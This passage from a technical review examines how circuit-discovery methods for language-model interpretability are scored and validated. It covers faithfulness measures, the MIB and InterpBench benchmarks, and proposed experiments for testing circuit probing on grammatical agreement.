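where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the replacements come from a sentence with a singular subject, so that $m$ is 4 for the full model and −4 with everything replaced. A circuit that reaches 2 has recovered 6 of the 8 points, and its faithfulness is 0.75.

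A circuit with faithfulness near 1 is sufficient, because its parts are enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. If $N \setminus C$ is the model with only the circuit replaced, a simple measure of necessity is

$$1 - f(N \setminus C).$$

Sufficiency and necessity can come apart. Two blocks that hold the same information are each sufficient, but neither is necessary.

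The full model is always a perfectly faithful circuit, so researchers also want circuits to be minimal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure how much a single connection $e$ contributes by deleting it:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\,\big|.$$

Here $s$ is the score on one prompt $x$ with answer $y$, $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without connection $e$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. In a minimal circuit, deleting any connection makes a noticeable difference.

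### What goes in place of the missing parts?

All these scores depend on what researchers replace the removed parts with. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2.5, and is 2.6 for plural subjects and 2.4 for singular ones. The three usual replacements test different things on "the keys to the cabinet".

| Replacement | New value | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Whether the model needs the neuron to be active at all |
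| Mean | 2.5 | Whether the model needs what the neuron carries about this prompt |
| Resampled from "the key to the cabinet" | 2.4 | Whether the difference between the two prompts passes through the neuron |

Zeroing this neuron could do damage even if the model didn't use the difference between 2.6 and 2.4, as with the steady neurons Yavuz found.

With resampling, the choice of the other prompt matters too. One of the most studied tasks in circuit research is completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Mueller and colleagues note that if the other prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random name, which is not quite the same as naming the right person. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic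 Interpretability*, cite earlier work showing that a different replacement can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Their software therefore reports several measures.

### Models with known circuits

The most direct way to test a score is to try it on a model whose circuit is already known. *Tracr* (2023) provides such models by translating a readable program, which determines every step, into a transformer's weights. But these models are unlike trained ones, and nobody expects to write a full language model this way.

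*InterpBench* (2024) comes closer to ordinary models, with 86 small transformers trained to implement circuits from Tracr. ACDC, a search that deletes connections with little effect on the output, was substantially better at finding the true circuits than two versions of subnetwork probing. This is a mild warning about circuit probing, because subnetwork probing is its closest relative. However, the benchmark tests whether a method can recover a whole circuit, whereas circuit probing looks for the neurons that compute one variable.

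Each InterpBench model performs only one task. The InterpBench paper treats the collection as a minimum standard, on the grounds that a method that fails on these models won't give faithful results on the most advanced ones. Success on them is weaker evidence than failure, because a method might work only on models that perform a single task.

### MIB's circuit track

MIB covers larger models, but its answers are less certain. Its four pretrained models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are finding the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the recipient sentences right but only 6% of the colour questions.

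In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes from this ranking, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate two scores from their faithfulness. If $k$ is the share of connections kept,

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best. The two can disagree because a circuit can do the task better than the full model by leaving out parts that work against the right answer. On the recipient task in Gemma-2 2B, one method's circuits had an average faithfulness of 3.20, compared with 1 for the full model.

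None of the four pretrained models has a known circuit, so Mueller and colleagues trained a fifth model, in the style of InterpBench, to do the recipient task with a circuit they had specified. This let them check how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. The table compares the results with how closely the same methods' circuits matched GPT-2 Small on the same task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, and EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps.

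| Method | True connections ranked first (AUROC) | Distance from GPT-2 Small (CMD) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, resampling | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG on activations, resampling | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The method in the second row, which replaces each connection in turn, found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small, but it ranked the true connections worse than chance in the model with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is very slow, and that the effect of replacing one connection may not predict the effect of replacing several at once. The two columns come from different models, so they don't prove that faithfulness is misleading, but they give little reason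 to think that the method with the most faithful circuits also finds the right connections.

EAP-IG on inputs did best on average across all the models and tasks. A method that learns a mask over connections was competitive on the two smallest pretrained models but needed too much memory for the others.

### MIB's variable track

The other track tests whether a method can locate a single variable, which is closer to the aim of circuit probing. It uses the same kind of swap as distributed alignment search (DAS) and checks the model's answer against the one a causal graph predicts. In 17 + 25, for instance, the units add up to more than 9, so there is a 1 to carry. If the carry variable takes its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

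Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with masks that select from a fixed set of units, either ordinary activation dimensions or sparse autoencoder features. They looked for where Llama-3.1 8B represents the position of the right answer in the list when it answers the easier science questions. Averaged over layers, swaps succeeded 74% of the time with DAS, 69% with ordinary dimensions and 55% with autoencoder features. DAS did best overall, and autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary dimensions.

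This is moderately good news for circuit probing, because it suggests that masks over ordinary units can find variables in models of this size. But the masks in MIB, like those of Prakash and colleagues, were trained on answers predicted by a causal graph, and circuit probing doesn't have such answers.

Every method did badly at finding the carried 1. Scores were at chance in Gemma-2 2B and reached only 65% in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may not contain this variable, or may encode it in a way that these methods can't detect. The first explanation is plausible, since Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds without carrying. If it's right, a low score is the correct result, and a higher-scoring method would be worse. Without ground truth, we can't tell from the benchmark whether a method is weak or the variable is missing.

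### The 2025 shared task

A competition built on MIB produced some improvements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the importance scores from several methods. On the recipient task in GPT-2 Small, its best combination had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. Another team dropped connections whose effect was positive in some samples of the data and negative in others, and obtained some of the best CMD scores. No method was best in every case, and the published results include no scores for the new methods on the model with a known circuit.

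The only team in the variable track extended DAS with non-linear functions. In Llama-3.1 8B, this raised the success rate for swapping a city's country from 58% to 70%, but didn't help with the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method might learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

### Ground truth or a plausible reference?

These tests therefore differ in how much anyone knows about the right answer.

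| Test | What counts as right | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracr* | The program that researchers compiled | Known by construction |
| *InterpBench* and MIB's fifth model | The circuit that training imposed | Known, though only for small models with one job |
| MIB's circuit track, pretrained models | The model's own preference between answers | No known circuit |
| MIB's variable track | A causal graph that researchers proposed | A hypothesis, which may be wrong |
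| Published circuits in language models | The circuit that an earlier study described | A plausible reference |

Published circuits can be poor references. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested one for completing the documentation of Python functions. It gave the same answers as its model on only 34% of new prompts, and several automatic searches found circuits of the same size that did slightly better.

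Even a known circuit can be hard to write down exactly. InterpBench specifies its circuits as sets of components. When Geng and colleagues translated one of these circuits into connections, they found that the 30 connections listed in the benchmark weren't enough. They needed 587 to reproduce the computation exactly.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng and colleagues then tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. They measured it as

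$$F(S) = -\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_S)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the circuit's probabilities $p_S$ are from the model's probabilities $p_M$. A score of 0 means that they are identical. To decide which circuit was really better, Geng and colleagues used a separate set of prompts and counted how often the circuit's top answer matched the model's. (For one task, completing a year, they counted valid years instead.) They call a pair misranked if the circuit that did worse on this count had the higher faithfulness. They compared only circuits of equal size, so a bigger circuit could not win just by keeping more of the model.

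They ran four search methods 30 times each on 14 tasks. Four tasks used pretrained language models, mostly GPT-2 Small, and ten came from InterpBench. The table gives the results for the pretrained models. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that masks connections. "Loss" is the average number of percentage points by which the wrongly favoured circuit matched fewer answers.

| Search method | Misranked, resampling | Loss | Misranked, zero | Loss |
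|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

With resampling, faithfulness scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random ranking, and the loss from choosing the worse circuit was usually small. Geng and colleagues ran each of 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so where a prompt has one answer, a loss of one percentage point means three answers out of 300. They counted any difference as a misranking, so chance probably accounts for some of these cases.

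Other cases may come from a real difference between the two measures, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.51 and "is" 0.49. A circuit that swaps these probabilities almost matches the model, with a KL divergence of 0.0008, but its top answer is wrong. A circuit that gives "are" 0.9 and "is" 0.1 has the right top answer but a much larger divergence of 0.49. The second circuit isn't obviously better.

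Some failures are harder to explain away. Geng and colleagues made circuits without any search, by swapping parts of a reference circuit for parts from outside it. Across the pretrained models, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs with resampling had a loss of at least five points. Using another faithfulness measure didn't solve the problem either. Among circuits from the search methods, all three measures they tried ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, though only 144 of those had a loss of five points or more.

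The known circuits in InterpBench usually did well against these edited versions. With resampling, at most 9.3% of comparisons on any task gave a higher score to an edited circuit that matched fewer answers than the known one, and the average loss never exceeded 0.34 points. Results could be much worse with zero replacement. On one task, the known circuit lost to a worse one in 71.7% of comparisons, and the share of answers matched by the winners was 61 points lower on average.

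But the test for which circuit is better also uses resampling. Geng and colleagues need some kind of replacement, because a circuit run inside an untouched model would just give the model's own answers. The very high rates with zero replacement therefore show that zeroing and resampling often give different answers about which circuit is better, and the test counts the resampling answer as correct. The rates with resampling are more convincing because both measurements use the same kind of replacement.

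### Restoring some of the original signals

Geng and colleagues blame misranking on what they call context distortion. During testing, a circuit's parts receive replaced signals from the rest of the model, so they may behave differently from how they behave in the full model. One circuit might score higher than another only because these unusual signals disrupt it less.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and faithfulness also ranked the worse circuit first on the second set of prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the original signals from outside them, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one combination ranked the better circuit first on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of signals, typically the inputs to a single component,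 was enough.

This is good evidence that signals from outside a circuit can determine which of two circuits looks better. It doesn't provide a better score, because researchers must already know which circuit is better to tell whether restoring those signals has helped, and the restored signals may supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute itself. The pairs were also selected, so 96% isn't an estimate of the share of misrankings caused by context distortion.

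Circuit probing avoids part of this problem because it leaves the earlier layers intact while it searches a block, so the block receives its normal input. Its ablation step is more susceptible to the problem, because switching neurons off gives every later block an input it may never have received.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues replaced the usual scores with statistical tests of what an ideal circuit should do. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. With $\Delta$ as the circuit's score minus the model's, an ideal circuit satisfies

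$$\left|\,P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac12\,\right| < \epsilon,$$

and they set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. In the independence test, they remove the circuit and check whether the rest of the model's score on a prompt is still related to the full model's score. If it is, the circuit has missed something relevant. The minimality test adds random, presumably useless paths to the circuit and checks whether any of the original connections matters as little as those do.

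| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Finding the recipient | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits passed all the tests, so a right circuit can pass them. The four circuits that researchers had found in trained models each failed at least one test, although they did much better than random circuits of similar size. In two of the four, Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections with little effect. A bad circuit could still pass if it is tested on too few prompts, because the tests assume that a circuit is ideal until the data show otherwise.

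They also propose easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. One closely resembles Lepori and colleagues' comparison with five random sets of neurons in GPT-2. Suppose removing the circuit did more damage than removing any of the five. If removing it does more damage than removing a share $q$ of all such sets, the chance of this result is $q^5$. The result therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the circuit does more damage than about 55% of random sets. To claim 90%, the circuit would have to do more damage than every one of 29 random sets. This calculation ignores the size of the damage, and a large gap between the circuit and the random sets is more convincing than the count alone.

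### How much do the circuits vary?

A circuit may score well and still depend on which prompts the researchers used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated searches from the EAP family on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the recipient task, subject-verb agreement and year completion.

The instability begins with individual connections. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP's faster estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

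They then repeated the whole search on 100 random resamples of the data, drawing prompts with replacement. The average overlap, on the same measure Li and Subramani used, was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was about 0.8 when they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resamples is above 0.8.

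Changing the settings of the search could matter even more. For completing a year in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits with 28 and 10 connections that shared only three. The circuits' answers differed from the full model's 19% and 20% of the time, so this error score gave no reason to prefer either one. The searches disagreed just as badly on the recipient task, but those circuits gave a different answer from the model about 70% of the time, so none of them was very useful.

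Méloux and colleagues leave open the possibility that a right circuit exists. Some of the variation may come from small samples or crude estimates, and better methods could reduce it. They also counted every connection equally, so a stable core could be hidden among connections that vary.

### Perfect scores in untrained models

Swapping a variable's value is usually a stricter test than removing it, but only if the method for finding the variable isn't too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens without a limit on flexibility. They replaced the rotation in DAS with any reversible function $\phi$, so the edited activation becomes

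$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h),\, \phi(h'))\big),$$

where $h'$ is the activation on the other input. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a function can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, the proof requires every input to produce a different activation and every possible answer to be reachable from some activation. The function can then work out which input it was given, carry out the algorithm itself and choose an activation that makes the network produce the answer.

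In practice too, swaps on the recipient task succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues also got near-perfect results in small trained models that couldn't do the task. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough, so the function's complexity does contain some information about the model.

Restricting $\phi$ to rotations, or other linear functions, avoids the problem, but it assumes that models store variables along straight directions. Some evidence, such as the helices that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers, suggests that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible $\phi$ should be. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to circuit probing, which can only keep or remove whole neurons. Even so, a circuit that passes a test is better evidence if the same search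 fails on an untrained model.

### What would a pass show on an opaque task?

Suppose a model grades essays, and researchers find a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.98 on 1,000 of them. The score is valid even though nobody can write a complete causal graph for what makes an essay good, because it depends only on the model's own grades. It shows that the circuit is enough to reproduce those grades on those essays when activations outside it are replaced in the chosen way. That would help researchers narrow down where to look, but it wouldn't establish whether the circuit responds to an essay's argument or its length, or whether an equally faithful circuit elsewhere in the model does something different.

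Testing a single variable could be more informative, but the test is weaker on an opaque task. If researchers swapped the circuit's value for essay length between two essays, they could predict whether the grade should rise or fall, but not by how much. A swap that merely disrupted the model would move the grade in the predicted direction about half the time. For a hidden value, such as whether the model believes that its grade is fair, researchers wouldn't know which essays differ in it, so they couldn't choose a pair to swap.

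Good results on Tracr or InterpBench would show that a method can find a known circuit in a small model that does one task. They wouldn't give its error rate in a model that does thousands, where redundancy and shared neurons are more likely to cause errors. Neither MIB nor the shared task reports results for circuit probing. Their circuit scores would also need adapting, because circuit probing finds one step inside one block. Even if the neurons it found in GPT-2 Small do compute the subject's number, their faithfulness would be close to zero, because replacing everything else in the model would remove the information they need from the sentence and stop later blocks from using their output to predict the verb.

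## What experiments would validate circuit probing on an opaque task?

Nobody appears to have tried circuit probing on a large model where the right answer is already known. Eight experiments would help address this. The first would build a known answer into a large model. The others would test circuit probing on a variable that people can label but whose causal graph they can't write down, such as the subject's grammatical number.

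Most of the designs have precedents in work on other methods, but applying them to circuit probing in a large model would be new. Several would not work for a hidden value such as belief, because researchers have only substitute labels for it and can't choose matching prompts.

### Plant a variable and hide its location

One team would train a large language model to follow a new rule, changing only a few chosen neurons. A second team would then use circuit probing to look for those neurons without knowing which ones were changed. The rule should depend on a variable that wouldn't have been useful to the model before this training. For example, the first team could divide common nouns into two arbitrary classes and train the model to continue a sentence with the invented word "dax" if its subject is in one class and "mib" if its subject is in the other.

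Researchers have already planted information in known neurons of language models. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) taught GPT-2 and Pythia models definitions of things that had become well known only after the models' training data ended. For each definition, they updated one weight vector for each of a random 1% of the MLP neurons, then measured how many of those neurons five methods could find. The best method, which learned a nearly binary mask, found 50% of them in the smallest GPT-2 and 37% in Pythia-6.9B when it selected 1% of the neurons. Random selection would find 1%. When the method selected 5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, it found 76% of the right ones, but about 85% of its selections were wrong.

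In *LACUNA*, Boglioni and Rousset (2026) planted personal details of invented people in chosen parameters of 1B and 7B models. They used these models to test methods for deleting information and found that methods whose outputs looked good often targeted the wrong parameters.

Both studies planted information for a model to recall. Planting a variable that a large model has to compute would be new. Chang and colleagues trained their masks to preserve a memorised sentence, whereas circuit probing trains masks to group outputs by a label, so their success rates are only indirect evidence of how well circuit probing would work.

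The first team would have to check that the new rule depends on the neurons it chose. Restoring those neurons' original weights should make the model lose the new rule and nothing else. The team should also prepare control models, trained on the same sentences but with "dax" and "mib" assigned at random, so that there is no variable to find.

Suppose there are ten planted models and ten shams, each with 72 blocks. If the second team guessed, it would pick the right block in two or more of the planted models less than 1% of the time, so beating chance is a low bar. The result would be convincing if the team found the right block in at least eight planted models, identified most of the right neurons within it, and falsely reported a circuit in no more than one sham. If the team reported circuits in most of the shams, or repeatedly chose the wrong block, we would have little reason to trust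 the method on a natural variable.

The experiment would also give researchers the detection rate they need to interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that a model uses some variable. If circuit probing finds 90% of planted variables and reports a variable in 5% of shams, an empty search lowers that chance to about 10%. If it finds only 40% of planted variables, with the same rate on shams, an empty search lowers the chance only to about 39%.

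These rates may be too optimistic, because a planted variable is probably tidier than a natural one. Training confines it to a few neurons and does nothing to encourage a second copy. The first team should also plant messier versions, with the variable duplicated in two blocks or spread as a direction across all the neurons of one block. Failure on the tidy version would be strong evidence against circuit probing, but success would show only that it can work in good conditions.

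### Move from templates to natural text, and from small models to large ones

A circuit found on template sentences might depend on the template. For example, in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched over connections for circuits involved in whether a model predicts a living agent or an inanimate cause, using pairs such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". In GPT-2 Small and three models with three to four billion parameters, they found circuits that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two sentences. The circuit used 1.74% of the connections in Qwen3-4B and between 7 and 13% in the other models. But the circuits carried over unevenly to other datasets about animacy.

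Punzo and colleagues also searched for the circuit using only pairs where the model's preference was right for both sentences, which were 45 to 50% of all pairs (guessing would give 25%). This is standard practice, but it doesn't show what the circuit does on the rest. A test of circuit probing should report results on all the prompts as well as on those the model gets right.

For subject-verb agreement, the researchers would first find a circuit using template sentences and then freeze it. They would test it on harder constructed sentences, such as "Behind the dancers, the surgeon near the assistants", which should continue with "is". The subject, "surgeon", is singular, but the first and last nouns are plural, so a circuit that tracked either of them would give the wrong number. Finally, they would test the circuit on sentences from books and news articles, with a person checking a sample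 of the labels.

The frozen circuit should still separate singular from plural subjects in all three sets, and removing it should harm agreement in each. If it worked only where the subject came first, the original label would have been wrong. If it worked on all the constructed sentences but not on natural text, circuit probing would have found a real circuit, but one too narrow to explain how the model normally handles agreement.

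Researchers should then run the same test on several sizes of one model family, such as Qwen3, which includes models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters. Punzo and colleagues' four models come from four families, so differences in size are mixed up with differences in training. Circuit probing found an agreement circuit in GPT-2 Small but not in GPT-2 Medium. One failure could be a quirk of a particular model, but if circuit probing works steadily less well as the Qwen3 models get larger, that would suggest the method doesn't scale.

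### Search where there should be nothing to find

Negative controls measure how often circuit probing succeeds for the wrong reason. The simplest is to assign the labels "singular" and "plural" at random, repeat the search, and remove the neurons it selects. Researchers have done this with probes and other ways of selecting units.

Researchers can shuffle the labels by sentence or by noun. If every sentence gets its own random label, there is no pattern to learn. If every noun gets its own random label, so that "key" is always labelled the same way, a mask can succeed by recognising nouns. The second control is harder to pass and more useful. It also shows why the test sentences need nouns that the search never saw, since grammatical number, unlike an arbitrary label, carries over to new nouns.

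Another control uses a variable that the model probably represents but shouldn't use for the behaviour being tested. In "the keys to the cabinet", the grammatical number of "cabinet" is easy to decode at the position where the model predicts the verb. A search may well be right to find a circuit for it, but removing that circuit shouldn't harm agreement with "keys" and might improve it. The $b^2$ circuit from the arithmetic models would have failed this control.

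Untrained weights are a third control. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a mask alone can extract a working image classifier from a network with random weights, so a mask might also pick out neurons that sort sentences by grammatical number in an untrained language model. This is plausible because attention in an untrained transformer spreads fairly evenly over the earlier words, so its output contains a mixture of all their vectors. Researchers could test a fully random copy of the model, and then a copy that keeps the trained word vectors but has random blocks. Only the decoding test applies to these copies, because neither can predict the right verb.

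Circuit probing would do well on these controls if the real circuit decoded grammatical number on new nouns at, say, 95% while the control circuits stayed near 50%, and if removing the real circuit did far more harm than removing any circuit found with shuffled labels. If removing the shuffled-label circuits did as much harm, the search would just be finding influential neurons. If decoding scores were also high in the untrained copies, a high score in the trained model would be weak evidence that training created the circuit.

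### Repeat the search

If the circuit really exists in the model, repeated searches should find the same one. Changing only the random seed is a weak test of this, because Lepori and colleagues start every mask entry at the same value, so a new seed changes little except the order of the examples. A better test would add small random differences to the starting values and use different nouns and sentence structures in each search.

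Punzo and colleagues repeated their search with three sets of prompts, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 on the measure that Li and Subramani used. All three sets used the same template, so this shows stability across words but not across sentence structures. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes treating an average overlap below 0.7 as a warning for claims about small sets of neurons. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.7 share 82% of their neurons.

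A fixed cut-off for overlap can mislead when circuits are large, because large circuits overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain half of a block's neurons have an expected overlap of about 0.33, compared with about 0.005 for sets that each contain 1%. Researchers should therefore report how far the overlap exceeds the chance level for circuits of that size.

Low overlap between the neurons found by different searches does not always invalidate the result. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* also raises a concern when more than about 30% of the chosen neurons have a closely correlated partner outside the set. A search could then choose either partner and do equally well. To check for this, researchers could test whether each circuit works on the other searches' prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. If the neurons differ but the circuits are interchangeable,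 circuit probing has located a computation without identifying a unique set of neurons. If each circuit works only on the prompts used to find it, the result reflects the choice of prompts rather than the model.

### Swap activations between sentences

Resampling from two kinds of sentence can distinguish a circuit that carries grammatical number from one that the model needs for some other reason. To test the circuit on "the keys to the cabinet", a researcher would resample its neurons once from a sentence with the same structure and a plural subject ("the letters to the manager"), and once from a sentence with the same structure and a singular subject ("the letter to the manager").

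Let $m$ be the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Two differences separate the effect of number from general damage:

$$\text{damage} = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{same}}, \qquad \text{number effect} = m_{\text{same}} - m_{\text{different}}.$$

Suppose $m$ is originally 3. With one circuit, it falls to 2.8 after a swap with the same number and to −1 after a swap with a different number. The damage is only 0.2 and the number effect is 3.8, as one would expect if the neurons carry number and little else. With another circuit, $m$ falls to 0.5 after the first swap and 0.4 after the second. The damage is then 2.5 and the number effect is only 0.1.

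Such damage can be large. In Yavuz's experiments on two-step questions, activations from an unrelated question shifted the model's preference about half as far as activations from the matching simpler question.

This test would extend circuit probing, which so far has only removed neurons. Researchers can swap whole neurons without knowing how several circuits combine in a block's output. But this also swaps anything else the neurons carry, so the test needs the sentence with the same number. Researchers should average over many such sentences so that differences in topic and vocabulary cancel out.

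Doubling the neurons' activations would be an easy additional check. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* multiplies activations by 0, 1 and 2. If a circuit pushes the model towards the right verb, removing it should weaken the preference and doubling it should strengthen it. If removing and doubling it both make the model worse, the circuit is more likely to be sensitive to disturbance in general.

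### Test each circuit on other tasks

A circuit for the subject's number should matter much more for agreement than for unrelated tasks. To test this, researchers would find circuits for several variables, remove each in turn, and measure performance on every task each time. The tasks might include agreement, reflexive pronouns, verb tense, animacy, addition and copying a word from earlier in the text. Lepori and colleagues ran a small version of this test on their two-task arithmetic model, and Li and Subramani ran larger ones with other methods. Chang and colleagues also checked specificity, and found that removing 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, chosen by their best method, made it forget 58% of a memorised sentence on average, but that those neurons also mattered for other memorised sentences.

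The researchers should say in advance which entries they expect to fall. A circuit for the subject's number ought to affect the choice between "has" and "have" as well as between "is" and "are", so damage to both would support the hypothesis, but damage to addition would not. They should also measure how well the damaged model predicts ordinary text, as Chang and colleagues did.

Six circuits can be paired one-to-one with six tasks in 720 ways. If the circuits were interchangeable, it would be very unlikely that removing each one harmed its own task most. That pattern would support circuit probing even if removing a circuit also harmed other tasks somewhat. If removing any of the circuits harmed every task about equally, researchers might still have found a step that all the tasks need, but they couldn't call it a circuit for grammatical number.

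### Remove several circuits at once

If removing a circuit doesn't hurt performance, the model may have a redundant copy. GPT-2 Medium is the obvious place to test this first, because removing the agreement circuit from the attention block in layer 7 or layer 18 caused only small drops. Researchers would remove both circuits at once, then remove random sets of the same size from the same two blocks for comparison.

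For circuits $A$ and $B$, Yavuz's measure for pairs of neurons gives the extra effect of removing both:

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(A \cup B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B),$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss from removing a circuit. If each removal alone weakens the preference for the right verb by 0.2 logits and removing both weakens it by 5, the extra effect is 4.6, which suggests that either circuit can replace the other.

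This calculation requires logits rather than accuracy. Suppose a model prefers "are" by 3 logits and each removal lowers that preference by 2. Neither removal alone changes the model's choice, but removing both does. Measured by accuracy, this looks like redundancy, even though the two effects just add up.

GPT-2 Medium has 48 blocks, which make 1,128 pairs, so removing every circuit that decodes number well and then restoring them one at a time would be quicker than testing each pair. If this removal reduced agreement accuracy much more than removing random sets of neurons did, and restoring any one of a few circuits brought accuracy back, that would explain the earlier failure and count in the method's favour. If agreement stayed intact with all these circuits removed, either the model doesn't use the information they carry or circuit probing has missed the neurons that matter.

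### Predict the results in advance

Researchers can easily settle on the prompts, blocks and thresholds that produce a good result, so they should publish their predictions before testing a new set of prompts. Yavuz wrote down definitions and decision rules before each step and listed the later changes. One change was to a threshold that no group of neurons had reached, which shows why it is useful to run a pilot on a small model before fixing the rules.

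For each prompt, researchers would predict whether the model's choice of verb changes when they replace the circuit's activations with those from a specified sentence. They should make the same set of predictions with a simpler method, a linear probe, by swapping activations along its direction between sentences. This comparison would be new for circuit probing in a large model.

Circuit probing could be compared with a linear probe using either the same number of labels or the same amount of computation. With 2,000 prompts of ten tokens each, a circuit-probing search of every block takes as much computation as a pass over 5.4 million tokens. Collecting activations for a linear probe takes one pass over 20,000 tokens, and fitting the probe adds little. With the same amount of computation, the linear probe could therefore learn from far more prompts, if someone could label them.

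Suppose circuit probing predicts the outcome correctly on 85% of 1,000 prompts and the probe does so on 80%. If exactly one of them is right on 150 of those prompts, the margin of error on the five-point difference is about 2.4 points, so the advantage is probably real. If the probe did as well or better, circuit probing would still identify a set of neurons, but the extra effort would not have produced a better account of what the model does.

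### How many random sets and prompts?

The number of random removals limits how surprising a result can be. If $n$ random sets of neurons come from the same block and $r$ of them do at least as much damage as the circuit, the rank test gives

$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

Lepori and colleagues used five random sets, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the difference in damage.

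Testing many blocks makes a false positive more likely. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of one at or below 5% by testing each of the $B$ blocks at a threshold of $5\%/B$, so each block needs at least $20B - 1$ random sets.

| Blocks tested | Example | Random sets per block | Removals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A block chosen in advance | 19 | 19 |
| 48 | GPT-2 Medium | 959 | 46,032 |
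| 72 | Qwen3-4B | 1,439 | 103,608 |
| 160 | A model with 80 layers | 3,199 | 511,840 |

Choosing the best block on one set of prompts and testing only that block on another doesn't correct for the selection, because a set of neurons that happened to be influential on the first prompts will usually be influential on the second too.

Researchers could reduce the computation by comparing only the largest drops. In each of 99 rounds, they would remove one random set from every block in turn and record the largest drop, measured relative to the usual effect of removals from that block. If the largest drop from the real circuits exceeds the largest drop in every round, the $p$ value is 0.01. For Qwen3-4B, this takes 7,128 random removals instead of 103,608.

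The test also requires random sets drawn from the whole block, because it treats the circuit as one more random set. The GPT-2 experiment drew them only from neurons outside the circuit. This choice can change the result. Shi and colleagues found that removing a published circuit for completing Python documentation did significantly more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model, but not more than removing random circuits from the whole model. In the arithmetic models, the circuits for the squares take up more than half of the block, so too few neurons remain outside them to form a random set of the same size.

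Beating random sets is still an easy test. Circuits found by searching with shuffled labels are a harder comparison because they went through the same selection, and the same formula applies to them.

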